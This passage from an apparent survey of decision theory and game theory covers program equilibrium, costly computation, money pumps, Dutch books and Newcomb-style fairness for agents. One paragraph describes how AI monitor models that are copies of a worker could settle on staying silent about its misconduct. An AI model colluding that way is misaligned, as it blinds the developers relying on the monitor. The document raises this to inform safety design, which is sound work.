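Automata of this kind need many rounds to cooperate, but programs that can read each other's code need only one. Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine two charitable funds with $10,000 each to give away. Both value each dollar spent on global warming at 2 units, and each values a dollar spent cleaning the streets of its own town at 3. If both give to global warming, each gets 40,000 units, and if both clean streets, each gets 30,000. If only one cleans streets, it gets 50,000 and the other gets 20,000, so the funds face a Prisoner's Dilemma.

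Now suppose that AI programs with public code manage the funds. Each designer submits a program, and each program sees the other's code before it moves. Tennenholtz (2004) and several earlier writers described a simple program for this setting that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two designers who both submit this program get 3 each. If one of them submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the designer who switched gets at most 1. It is therefore an equilibrium for both to submit the program, which game theorists call a program equilibrium.

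This equilibrium is fragile because the two programs have to match exactly, and the two funds would probably need different code for their different causes. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a more robust program, which cooperates with probability 1% and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its move. Two such programs would simulate each other forever without the 1% chance, which ends the chain of simulations after 100 levels on average. Every level then returns "cooperate". A designer who submits a program that always defects against it gets 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.04 instead of 3.

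Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, so readable code doesn't guarantee cooperation. As with bounded optimality, the standard applies to the designers' choice of programs and doesn't specify how an agent should reason when it reads an unfamiliar program.

### Inductive learners

The inductive agents of Oesterheld and colleagues, which test hypotheses and follow those whose predictions hold, can learn to cooperate without reading any code. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that if a long-run mix of outcomes gives each player more than it could guarantee itself with a single fixed move, some pair of these agents converges to that mix, or as close to it as we like. Conversely, if the agents consider at least the simplest hypotheses, each one's long-run average reward is at least that guaranteed amount.

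In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting guarantees a payoff of 1, so two inductive agents can converge to mutual cooperation, or to a mix in which both cooperate 60% of the time and one exploits the other the remaining 40%. In the mix, the exploiter averages 3.8 and the other player 1.8.

It may seem odd that such an agent can go on cooperating when defecting would pay 5. The reason is that the inductive standard ignores the rewards of options the agent didn't take. Suppose two agents cooperate except in increasingly rare rounds, when both defect. If one of them uses these rounds to test a hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises 5, the hypothesis earns 1 and its record falls by 4 each time. The agent then has grounds to reject it. (This works only if the hypothesis can't foresee the tests, since it could otherwise promise just 1 in those rounds.)

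An agent that minimises regret can't do the same. After 1,000 rounds of mutual cooperation it has earned 3,000, but constant defection against the same moves would have earned 5,000. Its regret is 2 per round, so it has to move towards defecting. Inductive agents care only about the current round, so the inductive result also differs from the "folk theorems" for repeated games, in which players cooperate because they fear later punishment. With grim trigger in an endless game, for example, cooperation is stable if a payoff in the next round is worth at least half as much as the same payoff now.

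The table summarises what each assumption about the players allows.

| Players | Rounds | What counts as rational | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | Known number | Only constant defection | Nobody can punish defection in the last round |
| Automata with fewer states than rounds | Known number | Full cooperation, among other outcomes | Neither player can pick out the last round |
| Automata with more states, but not exponentially many | Large known number | Near-cooperation, among other outcomes | Following the pattern uses up the states |
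| Automata with exponentially many states | Known number | Only constant defection | The players can follow the pattern and count |
| Programs that read each other's code | One | Cooperation or defection | A change of program changes the other's move |
| Inductive learners | Endless series | Any mix that gives both more than 1 | Tests of defection can keep failing |

Only two of the six rows give a single answer. In the other four, an evaluator who sees two agents defect can't conclude that either is irrational, and an evaluator who expects cooperation needs more evidence about which equilibrium the agents will reach.

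The inductive guarantee can also be very weak. In rock-paper-scissors, no fixed move guarantees anything better than a loss. The theorem therefore allows a pair of inductive agents in which one loses 95% of the time.

### Games with costly computation

Limits on memory rule out some strategies altogether. *Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) instead lets computation lower a player's utility. Each player chooses a program, and the player's utility depends on everyone's moves and on the complexity of the programs, such as their running time or memory use.

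With a single player, this works like the cost models described earlier. In one example, a player gets $2 for correctly saying whether a large number is prime, loses $1,000 for a wrong answer and gets $1 for declining to answer. The player should decline if working out the answer costs more than $1.

With two players, there may be no rational outcome. In rock-paper-scissors, where a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, the usual equilibrium is for both players to choose each move with probability 1/3. Halpern and Pass subtract 1 from a player's payoff if their program always makes the same move and 2 if it randomises. If both players randomise, each averages 0 − 2 = −2. A player who switches to always playing rock still averages 0 in the game but has only 1 subtracted, for a total of −1. Against any opponent, some fixed move does at least as well as randomising and has less subtracted, so nobody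 randomises in equilibrium. But if both players use fixed moves, at least one of them isn't winning and would gain by switching to the move that beats the other's, so no pair of programs is an equilibrium.

The same problem can arise without a charge for randomness. An earlier version of the work, *Game Theory with Costly Computation* (2008), considers players who have only fair coins. No fixed number of tosses gives three moves exactly equal chances. Ten tosses, for instance, have 1,024 possible results, so the most even split is 342, 341 and 341. A player can get exact thirds by tossing twice, assigning a move to each of three results and starting again on the fourth, but there is no limit on how long this may take. If only programs with a fixed time limit are free, the game again has no equilibrium.

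Halpern and Pass see the missing equilibria as a reason to rethink basic notions of game theory. They also show that equilibria exist under some natural conditions, such as free randomisation. Another option is to accept approximate equilibria. When both players randomise in the example above, neither can gain more than 1 by switching, so the pair is stable if finding and adopting a new program would lower a player's payoff by more than 1.

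The same framework offers another explanation of cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose both players use grim trigger for 100 rounds. A player who defects only in the last round gains 2 but has to keep track of the round number. If keeping track lowers the player's utility by more than 2, and remembering whether the other player has defected doesn't lower it at all, both players should cooperate to the end. This explanation fails if remembering a defection also lowers utility, because a player facing grim trigger would then do better by always cooperating, and grim trigger would no longer be a best response to itself.

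### Agents that can be copied, inspected or bound

The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda *Economic Theory and Game Theory* lists as an open problem which solution concept to use for interactions between AI systems. It suggests that subgame perfection may be too narrow when AI systems can credibly signal commitments. For example, in a Prisoner's Dilemma where one player moves first, the second player gets 5 by defecting after the first cooperates, but only 3 by cooperating. Under subgame perfection, a promise to return cooperation is therefore not credible, and both players defect. But if the second player can show that its code will return cooperation and that nobody can change the code in time, the first player gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. The evaluator should then treat the choice of code as a move in the game and apply the solution concept to that larger game.

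Program equilibrium is the natural starting point for agents that can inspect each other, although it assumes that they can read and understand the code that will actually run. Two copies of a neural network can easily check that their weights are identical, but predicting an unfamiliar network's behavior from its weights is much harder. The institute therefore asks how interpretable or observable agents need to be to one another, or to people, for cooperation to be possible.

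Best response is a doubtful assumption when an agent faces a copy of itself, because it holds the other agent's move fixed. Many AI agents will meet near-copies, such as systems trained in the same way on similar data. Suppose a near-copy makes the same choice as the agent with probability m. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence about the other's expects 3m from cooperating and 5(1 − m) + m from defecting, so it cooperates if m is above about 0.71. Whether real systems would reason this way depends on how developers train them. Conitzer and Oesterheld cite work in which one common learning method behaves more like causal decision theory, and other work in which different methods behave more like evidential decision theory.

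Jørgensen and colleagues also expect different notions of rationality to matter when AI agents meet copies of themselves or can see each other's parameters. An analyst can use their framework for agents that are only approximately rational or that improve by small steps, by writing either assumption as a rationality relation. But the framework describes agents that have settled into mutually consistent policies. Agents that learn at the same time may instead keep cycling through policies, and then no equilibrium concept describes their behavior.

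The choice of concept matters in practice when people don't want AI systems to cooperate. AISI points out that some safety proposals have AI models monitor one another and depend on those models being independent. Suppose a developer rewards a monitor for reporting a worker's misconduct, but both models would do better by keeping quiet. An analysis that assumes each model chooses its best response separately in a single round may predict that the monitor will report. If the models are copies, or can read each other's code, silence can also be an equilibrium, so a developer who relies on the monitor has to rule it out.

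## Comparing by consistency

Two agents that defect against each other can count as rational under one solution concept and irrational under another, so an evaluator also needs ways to compare the standards. One way is to look for conflicts within a standard. An evaluator can do this without an external score by testing whether an agent's preferences obey certain axioms, whether someone could lead the agent into a sure loss, and whether the agent would choose to keep following its own standard.

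### The expected-utility axioms

A lottery assigns a probability to each of several outcomes. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent ranks lotteries by expected utility, for some utility function, exactly when its preferences satisfy four axioms. The table gives the axioms as Thornley (2023) lists them in *There are no coherence theorems*, along with an example of an agent that violates each one.

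| Axiom | Requirement | An agent that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any X and Y, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent | Can't rank a Fabergé egg against a lost wedding album, even if someone adds $1 to the egg |
| Transitivity | If X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z | Prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A |
| Independence | If the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance p of X to the same chance of Y, with Z otherwise | Prefers a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000 |
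| Continuity | If the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse | Prefers $2 to $1, but won't accept any risk of death, however small, to get $2 instead of $1 |

No utility function fits both choices in the independence example. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice requires u($3,000) > 0.8 u($4,000). The second requires 0.2 u($4,000) > 0.25 u($3,000), and multiplying both sides by 4 gives 0.8 u($4,000) > u($3,000).

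An agent that violates completeness has a "preferential gap" between some options, which differs from indifference. An agent that is indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer either pot if a dollar is added to it. If the agent instead has a gap between two options, adding a dollar to one doesn't make the agent prefer it. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* (2026) quotes the game theorist Robert Aumann, who called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms. Without completeness, a family of utility functions can replace the single utility function, and the agent prefers X to Y only when every function in the family assigns X a higher utility.

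Forcing an agent to choose can make a gap in its preferences look like a worse fault. Suppose the egg's owner has to choose, and she picks the egg minus $1 over the album on Monday and the album over the egg on Tuesday. If we read these picks as strict preferences, they form a circle, because she also prefers the egg to the egg minus $1. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) warns that forced choices can make a fully rational agent look boundedly rational. It adds that developers usually don't let people answer that two options are incomparable when they collect preference data for aligning AI systems.

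The axioms don't settle the dispute over Newcomb's problem, because CDT and EDT agents can rank all lotteries identically and disagree only about which lottery each choice amounts to. The axioms are also easy to satisfy, since an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes obeys all four.

### Sure loss

Suppose an agent pays $0.60 for a ticket worth $1 if it rains tomorrow, and another $0.60 for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. It has spent $1.20 and will get back $1 whatever the weather. A set of bets that guarantees a loss like this is called a Dutch book. Bruno de Finetti proved that an agent can avoid Dutch books if and only if its probabilities are consistent with one another. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes using this theorem to test AI models.

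A money pump does the same to preferences. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) imagines a professor choosing among three contracts: a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). She prefers A to B and B to C for the prestige, but C to A for the money. Starting with A, she swaps it for C, then C for B, then B for A, paying the dean $20 each time. She ends up with her original contract and $60 less.

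A professor who knew all three offers in advance would stop after the first swap. She would foresee that taking the second swap leads to taking the third, after which she would have A and be $60 poorer. She would rather keep C, which she wanted, and be only $20 poorer.

Gustafsson therefore gives a version that works on people who plan ahead. The dean announces three offers, and the professor again starts with A:

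1. She can pay $20 and leave with A.
2. If she refuses, she can swap A for B at no charge.
3. If she refuses again, she can swap A for C at no charge.

She would accept the third offer, because she prefers C to A. At the second offer, she is therefore choosing between B and C, and she would take B. At the first offer, she is choosing between A minus $20 and B. If she prefers A to B by more than $20, she pays, although she could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers.

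The argument assumes that what is rational at each point depends only on the options still open, a principle Gustafsson calls "decision-tree separability". Someone who could stick to a plan of refusing all three offers would lose nothing. Gustafsson holds that preferences are irrational in every situation if, in some possible situation, they would force an agent to pay for what it could have kept for free. He doesn't claim that such deans are common.

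### Self-endorsement

In *Desiderata for decision theory*, Benson-Tilsen calls an agent "reflectively stable" if it endorses its present and future beliefs and actions, so that it has no incentive to change how it selects them. This matters in practice for an agent that can rewrite its own code.

Suppose a CDT agent learns on Monday that a 99% accurate predictor will examine it on Tuesday and offer it Newcomb's problem on Wednesday. Rewriting itself on Monday to one-box would cause the predictor to expect one-boxing. CDT calculates that the rewrite raises the agent's expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,000, so the agent would pay up to $979,000 to make this change.

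If the predictor had already examined the agent on Sunday, the rewrite couldn't affect what is in the boxes and would only make the agent give up the $1,000 in the transparent box, so the agent would still two-box. A CDT agent that can rewrite itself will therefore one-box against predictions made after the rewrite and two-box against those made before it. Two copies of this agent could face the same predictor on the same day and choose differently, only because one had the chance to rewrite itself a few days before the other.

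EDT also fails the test, because an EDT agent facing transparent boxes would pay to bind itself to one-boxing before it sees them. Both theories fail in counterfactual mugging, where a predictor tosses a coin. On tails she asks the agent for $100, and on heads she pays it $10,000 if she predicts that it would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a commitment to pay is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, but after tails, CDT and EDT agents both refuse because paying only loses them $100.

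Benson-Tilsen suspects that building an agent that is stable in a technical sense isn't hard, but finding a natural and interpretable decision procedure with this property is. For example, an agent that does nothing and prefers that nothing happen has no incentive to change itself.

### A scheme against causal decision theorists

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes an offer that a CDT agent accepts even though it loses money on average. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer wouldn't take. Her predictions are 75% accurate, and the buyer knows all this.

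Whichever box the buyer takes, it contains money only 25% of the time. Buying a box therefore loses $0.25 on average (0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25), so an EDT agent buys nothing.

A CDT agent reasons from its beliefs about a prediction that it can no longer affect. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be its probabilities that the seller predicted no purchase, box 1 or box 2. Box 1 contains money with probability p₀ + p₂, and box 2 with probability p₀ + p₁. These two probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one is 1/2 or more. The agent values that box at $1.50 or more and expects to gain at least $0.50 by buying it.

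A reader of the forum post *How does this allow extracting money from CDTheorists?* objected that a CDT agent would foresee the loss and refuse the scheme. The reply was that $0.75 is the expected content of a box given that the agent takes it, and a CDT agent doesn't condition on the choice it is making. Once the agent has paid, it updates on its choice and regrets the purchase.

Oesterheld and Conitzer turn this average loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and plans to offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The CDT agent knows it would buy a box on Tuesday, and on Monday it treats that purchase like any other future event and expects to lose $0.25 on it. It therefore pays the $0.20, although it could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

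The seller can profit from a CDT agent even if she predicts its choices only slightly better than chance. If she is right 60% of the time, she can put $2.40 in the box she expects the buyer to leave. The CDT agent values at least one of the boxes at $1.20 or more, so it buys one for $1, but on average it receives only 0.4 × $2.40 = $0.96. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that had played about 2.2 million rounds of rock-paper-scissors against people and won 61% more often than it lost. A seller who has the code of a deterministic program can predict its choices perfectly.

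A buyer who tosses a coin that the seller can't predict would profit. But CDT never strictly prefers tossing the coin to taking the box that looks best, so some CDT agents won't toss it. The seller can also empty both boxes if she sees a coin. Randomising then loses money, and CDT rules it out.

Another defence is that the $0.20 payment reflects a harmless change of perspective, since CDT's advice also changes over time in Newcomb's problem, as does EDT's when the boxes are transparent. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that in those cases the agent loses its influence over the boxes or sees inside them in the meantime. Nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday, because the seller has already made her prediction.

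Supporters could also modify the theory. If a CDT agent follows on Tuesday the plan it would have chosen on Monday, it saves the $0.20, but it still loses on average if it faces only the single offer. Another modification uses several probability distributions and judges each option by the distribution under which it does worst. If the distributions include one where box 1 is probably empty and one where box 2 is, the agent buys neither. It still two-boxes in Newcomb's problem, because doing so gains an extra $1,000 under every distribution. Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude from the example that CDT is untenable in its orthodox form.

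### Paying not to look

Evidential decision theorists also face an embarrassing case. Wells's *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* describes Viewcomb, a version of Newcomb's problem with a 90% reliable predictor in which the agent may look inside the opaque box before choosing. Looking is free, but the agent must pay a fee to choose without looking.

An EDT agent knows that if it looks, it will take both boxes whatever it sees. Taking both is evidence that the predictor left the opaque box empty, so the agent expects only 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000 if it looks. If it doesn't look, it will take only the opaque box, and it expects 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000 minus the fee. It will pay up to $799,000 not to look. This conflicts with I. J. Good's theorem that gathering free evidence before a decision is always rational. A CDT agent looks, which costs nothing, and takes both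 boxes.

If the EDT agent looked and then one-boxed anyway, it would get the same box without paying the fee. It pays only to protect itself from its own later choice, as the CDT agent did with its $0.20. Wells doesn't think the results in this case refute EDT, since EDT agents still end up richer than CDT agents on average, and the predictor doesn't give the two groups equal opportunity.

An updateless EDT agent avoids both payments. It declines the seller's boxes, and in Viewcomb it looks for free and one-boxes even if it sees the million. But when it one-boxes, it gives up $1,000 it could simply take, because of what would have happened in situations that are no longer possible. This violates decision-tree separability, so an evaluator who accepts Gustafsson's arguments in full must also reject updateless agents.

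### Whether incomplete preferences lead to losses

The same principle is central to a dispute about completeness. Suppose the egg's owner has a gap between the egg and the album, and also between the egg minus $1 and the album. She may swap the egg for the album and then the album for the egg minus $1, which leaves her a dollar poorer. But her preferences don't require her to make either swap, so a trader can't reliably take her money this way.

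Gustafsson constructs a scheme that does require the loss. She holds the egg and knows that she will get up to four offers, each made only if she refuses the one before:

1. pay $1 and leave with the egg;
2. pay $2 and leave with the egg;
3. swap the egg for the album;
4. swap the egg for the album minus $1.

At the fourth offer she might accept or refuse, because of the gap. Refusing the third offer could therefore leave her with the album minus $1, and couldn't get her anything she prefers to the album. Gustafsson argues that she must avoid such a risk, so she would accept the third offer. At the second offer she is then choosing between the egg minus $2 and the album, and might take either. Refusing the first offer could thus leave her with the egg minus $2, and couldn't get her anything she prefers to the egg minus $1. So she accepts the first offer and pays $1 for an egg she could have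 kept for nothing.

Thornley replies that the agent can adopt a policy of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. Under this policy, the owner wouldn't pay $2 after refusing to pay $1, or take the album minus $1 after refusing the album. If she refuses the first offer, she ends up with the egg or the album and has lost nothing. Thornley argues that the policy never makes an agent act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers. Gustafsson would object that an option she has turned down is a sunk cost and shouldn't affect what she does now.

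John Wentworth once saw nothing wrong with an agent that prefers whichever pizza it already has, mushroom or anchovy, and so never trades. In Wentworth and Lorell's *Why Not Subagents?*, he says that he was mistaken and that incomplete preferences do lead to dominated strategies, which are worse than an available alternative in some respect and better in none. Suppose the agent has a mushroom pizza and can swap it for anchovy, then swap the anchovy for a mushroom pizza plus $1. If it accepts only swaps that it strictly prefers, it refuses the first and doesn't get the dollar. However, an agent with the same incomplete preferences could plan ahead and make both swaps, so the loss depends on the agent's trading rule as well as its preferences.

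In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen uses theorems to argue that agents with incomplete preferences need not play dominated strategies. One remaining worry is "trammelling", where the rule that prevents losses also closes the gaps in the agent's preferences. For example, once the owner has turned down the egg, she has to act as if she preferred the album to the egg minus $1. A commenter on the paper argued that Petersen's proposal just makes all the trammelling happen at the start.

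### Whether the arguments bind AI agents

Writers on AI safety have often argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems will maximise expected utility, because theorems show that any other agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies. Thornley reviewed the theorems they cite and found that none shows this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem isn't about losses. Dutch book theorems restrict an agent's probabilities, not its preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

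A critic replied with a short theorem about an agent that names a price for every switch between two situations. If the agent would pay to move from one situation to a second and from the second to a third, and would then return to the first for nothing, someone could profit by leading it through the cycle. An agent that nobody can exploit must therefore demand payment for the last step. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that it rules out only cycles. The critic had already noted that an agent with a price for every switch has complete preferences by assumption. The two eventually agreed that no theorem derives expected-utility maximisation from the absence of dominated strategies alone, though the critic thought it odd to define a "coherence theorem" as one that would.

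Even a sound argument that rationality requires the axioms wouldn't show that AI systems will obey them. Gustafsson's conclusion holds whether or not any exploiter exists, but a forecast about AI systems needs a reason why training or competition would remove violations of the axioms. Whether they would depends on how often the systems meet exploiters and how much they lose. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites an argument by the philosopher Adam Bales that behaving as an expected-utility maximiser can have considerable drawbacks and limited benefits.

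Designers may also want an agent's preferences to have gaps. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* builds on Thornley's proposal for making AI systems easier to shut down. An assistant would have complete preferences about how to do its current task, but a gap between histories in which its users give it different tasks at different times. It would then have no reliable tendency to manipulate people into giving it easier tasks.

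### When checking for consistency is too hard

An agent with limited computing power can't pass these tests in full, because it isn't logically omniscient. Suppose an agent gives two equivalent long formulas probabilities of 0.3 and 0.5. Someone who knew they were equivalent could buy a $1 bet on the first from the agent for $0.30, sell the agent a $1 bet on the second for $0.50, and make a guaranteed $0.20. But a truth table for 100 variables has about 10^30 rows, and no known method settles every such question in polynomial time. Critch and Krueger wrote in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) that nobody knew of a satisfactory set of axioms for agents with limited computation.

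Preferences raise the same problem. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* reports a result by the economist Modibo Camara that for a large class of utility functions, agents can't tractably make choices that obey the axioms. They can aim for approximately the highest utility and accept some inconsistency, or obey the axioms and give up even approximate optimality. For instance, a courier that always visits addresses in alphabetical order is consistent, but its routes may be much longer than necessary. A courier that uses a good rule of thumb may drive much less but sometimes prefer route A to B, B to C, and C to A.

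A weaker test limits the exploiter as well as the agent. Logical induction does this for probabilities by counting only efficient traders.

An evaluator can also check a finite list of choices for consistency. The economist Sydney Afriat proved that choices from a set of budgets fit some utility function exactly when they contain no contradiction of a certain kind, and *Revealed Rationality* applies this theorem to AI models. Suppose a model buys 2 apples and 5 oranges when apples cost $1 and oranges $2, and 5 apples and 2 oranges when the prices are reversed. It spends $12 each time, although the other basket would have cost $9. If the model always wants more fruit, the first purchase shows that it prefers the first basket, and the second shows that it prefers the second. A computer can quickly search thousands of purchases for such contradictions, but finding none shows only that the purchases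 on the list are consistent.

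## Comparing by results: when two agents have the same chances

An agent can pass every consistency test and still earn very little, so an evaluator will also want to compare results. In Newcomb's problem, the results seem to favour EDT agents, who take one box and usually leave with $1,000,000, over CDT agents, who take both and usually leave with $1,000. In 1981 the philosopher David Lewis, a two-boxer, reported that one-boxers were asking "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" The argument is still known by that question.

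Two-boxers reply that the one-boxers had more money in front of them. Nearly everyone who left with $1,000,000 would have gotten $1,000 more by taking both boxes, and nearly everyone who left with $1,000 would have gotten nothing by one-boxing.

Wells points out that a common version of the argument is circular. It starts from the higher expected return on one-boxing and adds that a rational agent maximises expected return. But "expected return" here means the average given that one makes the choice, so the added premise is just EDT. Wells prefers to treat the argument as an inference to the best explanation, from the fact that one-boxers are richer to the conclusion that they choose better. This version fails if something else better explains why they are richer.

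### Blue eyes

In Wells's counterexample, an observer fills the opaque box only if she judges that the agent has blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, plays every month and takes one box. Green, who has green eyes, takes both. Blue almost always gets $1,000,000 and Green almost always gets $1,000, but only Blue wastes $1,000 every month. EDT also recommends taking both boxes here. Agents know the colour of their own eyes, so they learn nothing new about the observer's judgement from their choice.

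Agents' earnings are better evidence of their rationality when they all have the same chances. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000, and an agent can take the box for free or buy it for $3,000. Agents who take it for free average 0.5 × $6,000 − 0.5 × $4,000 = $1,000, while those who buy it average −$2,000. Both groups have the same chances, so the difference is due only to the choice to buy.

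Wells thinks Newcomb's problem resembles the blue-eyes case. If the predictor looks for some feature of the brain that one-boxers tend to have, she rewards people for that feature before they choose. One difference is that Green could never have become rich by being a reliable one-boxer, whereas reliable one-boxers do become rich in Newcomb's problem. Whether this difference matters depends on what it takes for two agents to have the same chances.

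### Three conditions for a fair comparison

Suppose 1,000 one-boxers and 1,000 two-boxers play a version of Newcomb's problem with $10,000 in the transparent box and a predictor who is right 90% of the time.

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxers | 900 get $1,000,000 | 100 get nothing | $900,000 |
| Two-boxers | 100 get $1,010,000 | 900 get $10,000 | $110,000 |

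One-boxers are far ahead on average. But two-boxers are $10,000 ahead among people with a full box, and also among people with an empty one. Both sides accept these figures but disagree about which people to compare.

**Same evidence.** Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, compares agents who have the same options, beliefs and values. *Riches and Rationality* (Gallow 2019) explains this condition in a dialogue between Erica, a one-boxer, and Chloe, a two-boxer. The agents must agree on the probability of each state of the world, both overall and given each choice. All 2,000 players meet this condition, so Erica compares the two averages and finds that the one-boxers' is higher.

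The condition rules out some comparisons. In another of Gallow's games, the containers are transparent cups. The right cup always holds $10, and the left cup holds $100 only if the predictor expected the player to leave the $10 behind. Fred sees the $100 and takes only that. Erica sees an empty left cup and takes the $10. Fred ends up richer, but he had different evidence from Erica, and anyone else who saw what he saw could have taken both cups and had $110.

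**Same circumstances.** Lewis and Wells hold fixed everything that the agent's act can't affect. Wells uses Lewis's "dependency hypothesis", a complete account of how the things an agent cares about depend causally on what it does now. In Newcomb's problem, they therefore compare only people whose opaque boxes have the same contents, and among those people two-boxers get more money.

Yudkowsky and Soares, who developed FDT, call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in the dilemma at hand. Behaviour here includes what the agent would do, since a predictor can respond to that. The condition excludes problems that reward a way of deciding rather than the behaviour it produces. They imagine "alphabetical decision theory", which picks whichever act comes first in the alphabet. Its followers get rich if a predictor pays exactly those who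 use it, but that is no reason to adopt it. Newcomb's predictor pays anyone who predictably takes one box, whatever their reason, so it doesn't reward a way of deciding in this sense.

The three conditions give the following winners.

| Condition | Newcomb's problem | Transparent version | Theory with the same verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same evidence | One-boxing | Two-boxing | EDT |
| Same circumstances | Two-boxing | Two-boxing | CDT |
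| Behaviour only | One-boxing | One-boxing | FDT |

In the transparent version, people who see a full box have different evidence from people who see an empty one. Under the same-evidence condition, we therefore compare people only within each group, and in both groups two-boxers get more than one-boxers by the amount in the smaller box.

Each condition also has its own difficulties. Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, questions whether two-boxers lacked the opportunity to become rich. In his example, Jones can press a button marked O, which pays $1,000, or one marked M, which pays nothing. Black has put a chip in Jones's brain that detects a pattern of activity that always occurs before a decision to press M, but may also occur without one. Whenever the chip detects the pattern, Black adds $1,000,000 to what each button pays. Jones knows this, presses O and gets $1,000.

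Nobody prevented Jones from pressing M, and Black had made sure that nobody could press M without getting the million, so Ahmed concludes that Jones did have an opportunity to get it. He addresses his argument to people who accept Harry Frankfurt's examples from the free-will debate, in which someone standing by to intervene removes an agent's alternatives without ever acting. A causalist can escape the conclusion by denying that such a bystander removes any opportunities, so what counts as an opportunity is in dispute.

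Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that the behaviour-only condition isn't precise yet. A game could punish any agent that acts the same as a copy of Fiona, an FDT agent. The punishment depends only on behaviour, but Fiona always loses and a CDT agent may win. It seems fairer to compare Fiona's result with the CDT agent's result in a game that punishes it for acting the same as a copy of itself. Yudkowsky and Soares know of no general way to turn a problem that is unfair to one theory into a corresponding problem that is unfair to another.

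### Gallow's search for a common standard

Gallow's dialogue follows Chloe as she tries to state the causalist's idea of equal opportunity as a formula. Erica's own formula for the average return on an act A is

ER(A) = Σ Pr(K | A) V(A, K),

where K ranges over the states that the agent can't affect and V(A, K) is the value of doing A in state K. This gives $900,000 for one-boxing and $110,000 for two-boxing.

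Chloe objects that these averages come from different long runs, one with mostly full boxes and one with mostly empty ones. Erica replies that an agent picks its long run by picking an act. Chloe answers that the predictor could have made every prediction before the first round, so the agent's choices can't determine which long run it faces.

She first proposes using the same probabilities of K for both acts. Erica points out that these depend on the agent. If it two-boxes with probability t, the box is full with probability 0.9 − 0.8t, which could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9. Chloe then fixes the long run by the act actually chosen. Her formula for the average return on A in the long run of someone who does B is

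CER(A | B) = Σ Pr(K | B) V(A, K).

| Long run | One-boxing averages | Two-boxing averages |
|---|---|---|
| The one-boxer's | $900,000 | $910,000 |
| The two-boxer's | $100,000 | $110,000 |

In the two-boxer's circumstances, one-boxing would average only 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $100,000. Chloe suggests that an act is irrational if the alternative would earn more in the same long run. By this test, one-boxing is irrational and two-boxing isn't.

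The test fails in a game with two doors, where a predictor who is right 80% of the time puts $100 behind the door she expects the player not to open. A player who always opens the black door averages $20, but opening the white door in the same long run would average $80. The same holds with the colours reversed, so neither choice is rational by this test.

Chloe next evaluates a strategy of opening each door half the time. In a long run where half the predictions are "black", every strategy seems to average $50. However, if the predictor can foresee her choice on each occasion, Chloe would still find the money only 20% of the time. An unpredictable player would average $50. A player who always opened the white door in that long run would also be unpredictable, since the predictor would be right about them only half the time. So Chloe can compare two strategies over the same long run only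 by ignoring the predictor's accuracy for at least one of them.

Chloe could treat both players as unpredictable, but this has a drawback in a game with two envelopes. Envelope Y always contains $20. Envelope X contains $100 if a 90% reliable predictor expected the player to take Y, and is empty otherwise. Chloe's method leads her to take X seven times in eight, because at that frequency X and Y both seem to be worth $20. She actually averages 1/8 × $20 + 7/8 × 0.1 × $100 = $11.25, while a player who always took Y would get $20.

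In the end Chloe gives up on a shared long run. She lets each agent face its own and measures how much the agent loses there by not choosing differently:

loss(A) = CER(not A | A) − CER(A | A).

An act is irrational if the alternative has a smaller loss.

| Choice | Earns | Alternative would earn | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | $900,000 | $910,000 | $10,000 |
| Both boxes | $110,000 | $100,000 | −$10,000 |
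| Either door | $20 | $80 | $60 |
| Envelope X | $10 | $20 | $10 |
| Envelope Y | $20 | $90 | $70 |

Two-boxing is rational again, and so is choosing either door. The negative loss means that the two-boxer's choice created $10,000. Chloe concludes that rationality shows in the wealth an agent creates rather than the wealth it ends up with.

The proposal gives an answer in all three games, but it recommends envelope X, which earns half as much as Y. Erica finds this absurd, while Chloe accepts that rational people can predictably end up worse off. The measure also can't serve as independent evidence for CDT, because calculating what an agent created requires knowing what the other act would have earned with the prediction held fixed, and one-boxers deny that this figure matters.

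### Newcomb Coin Toss

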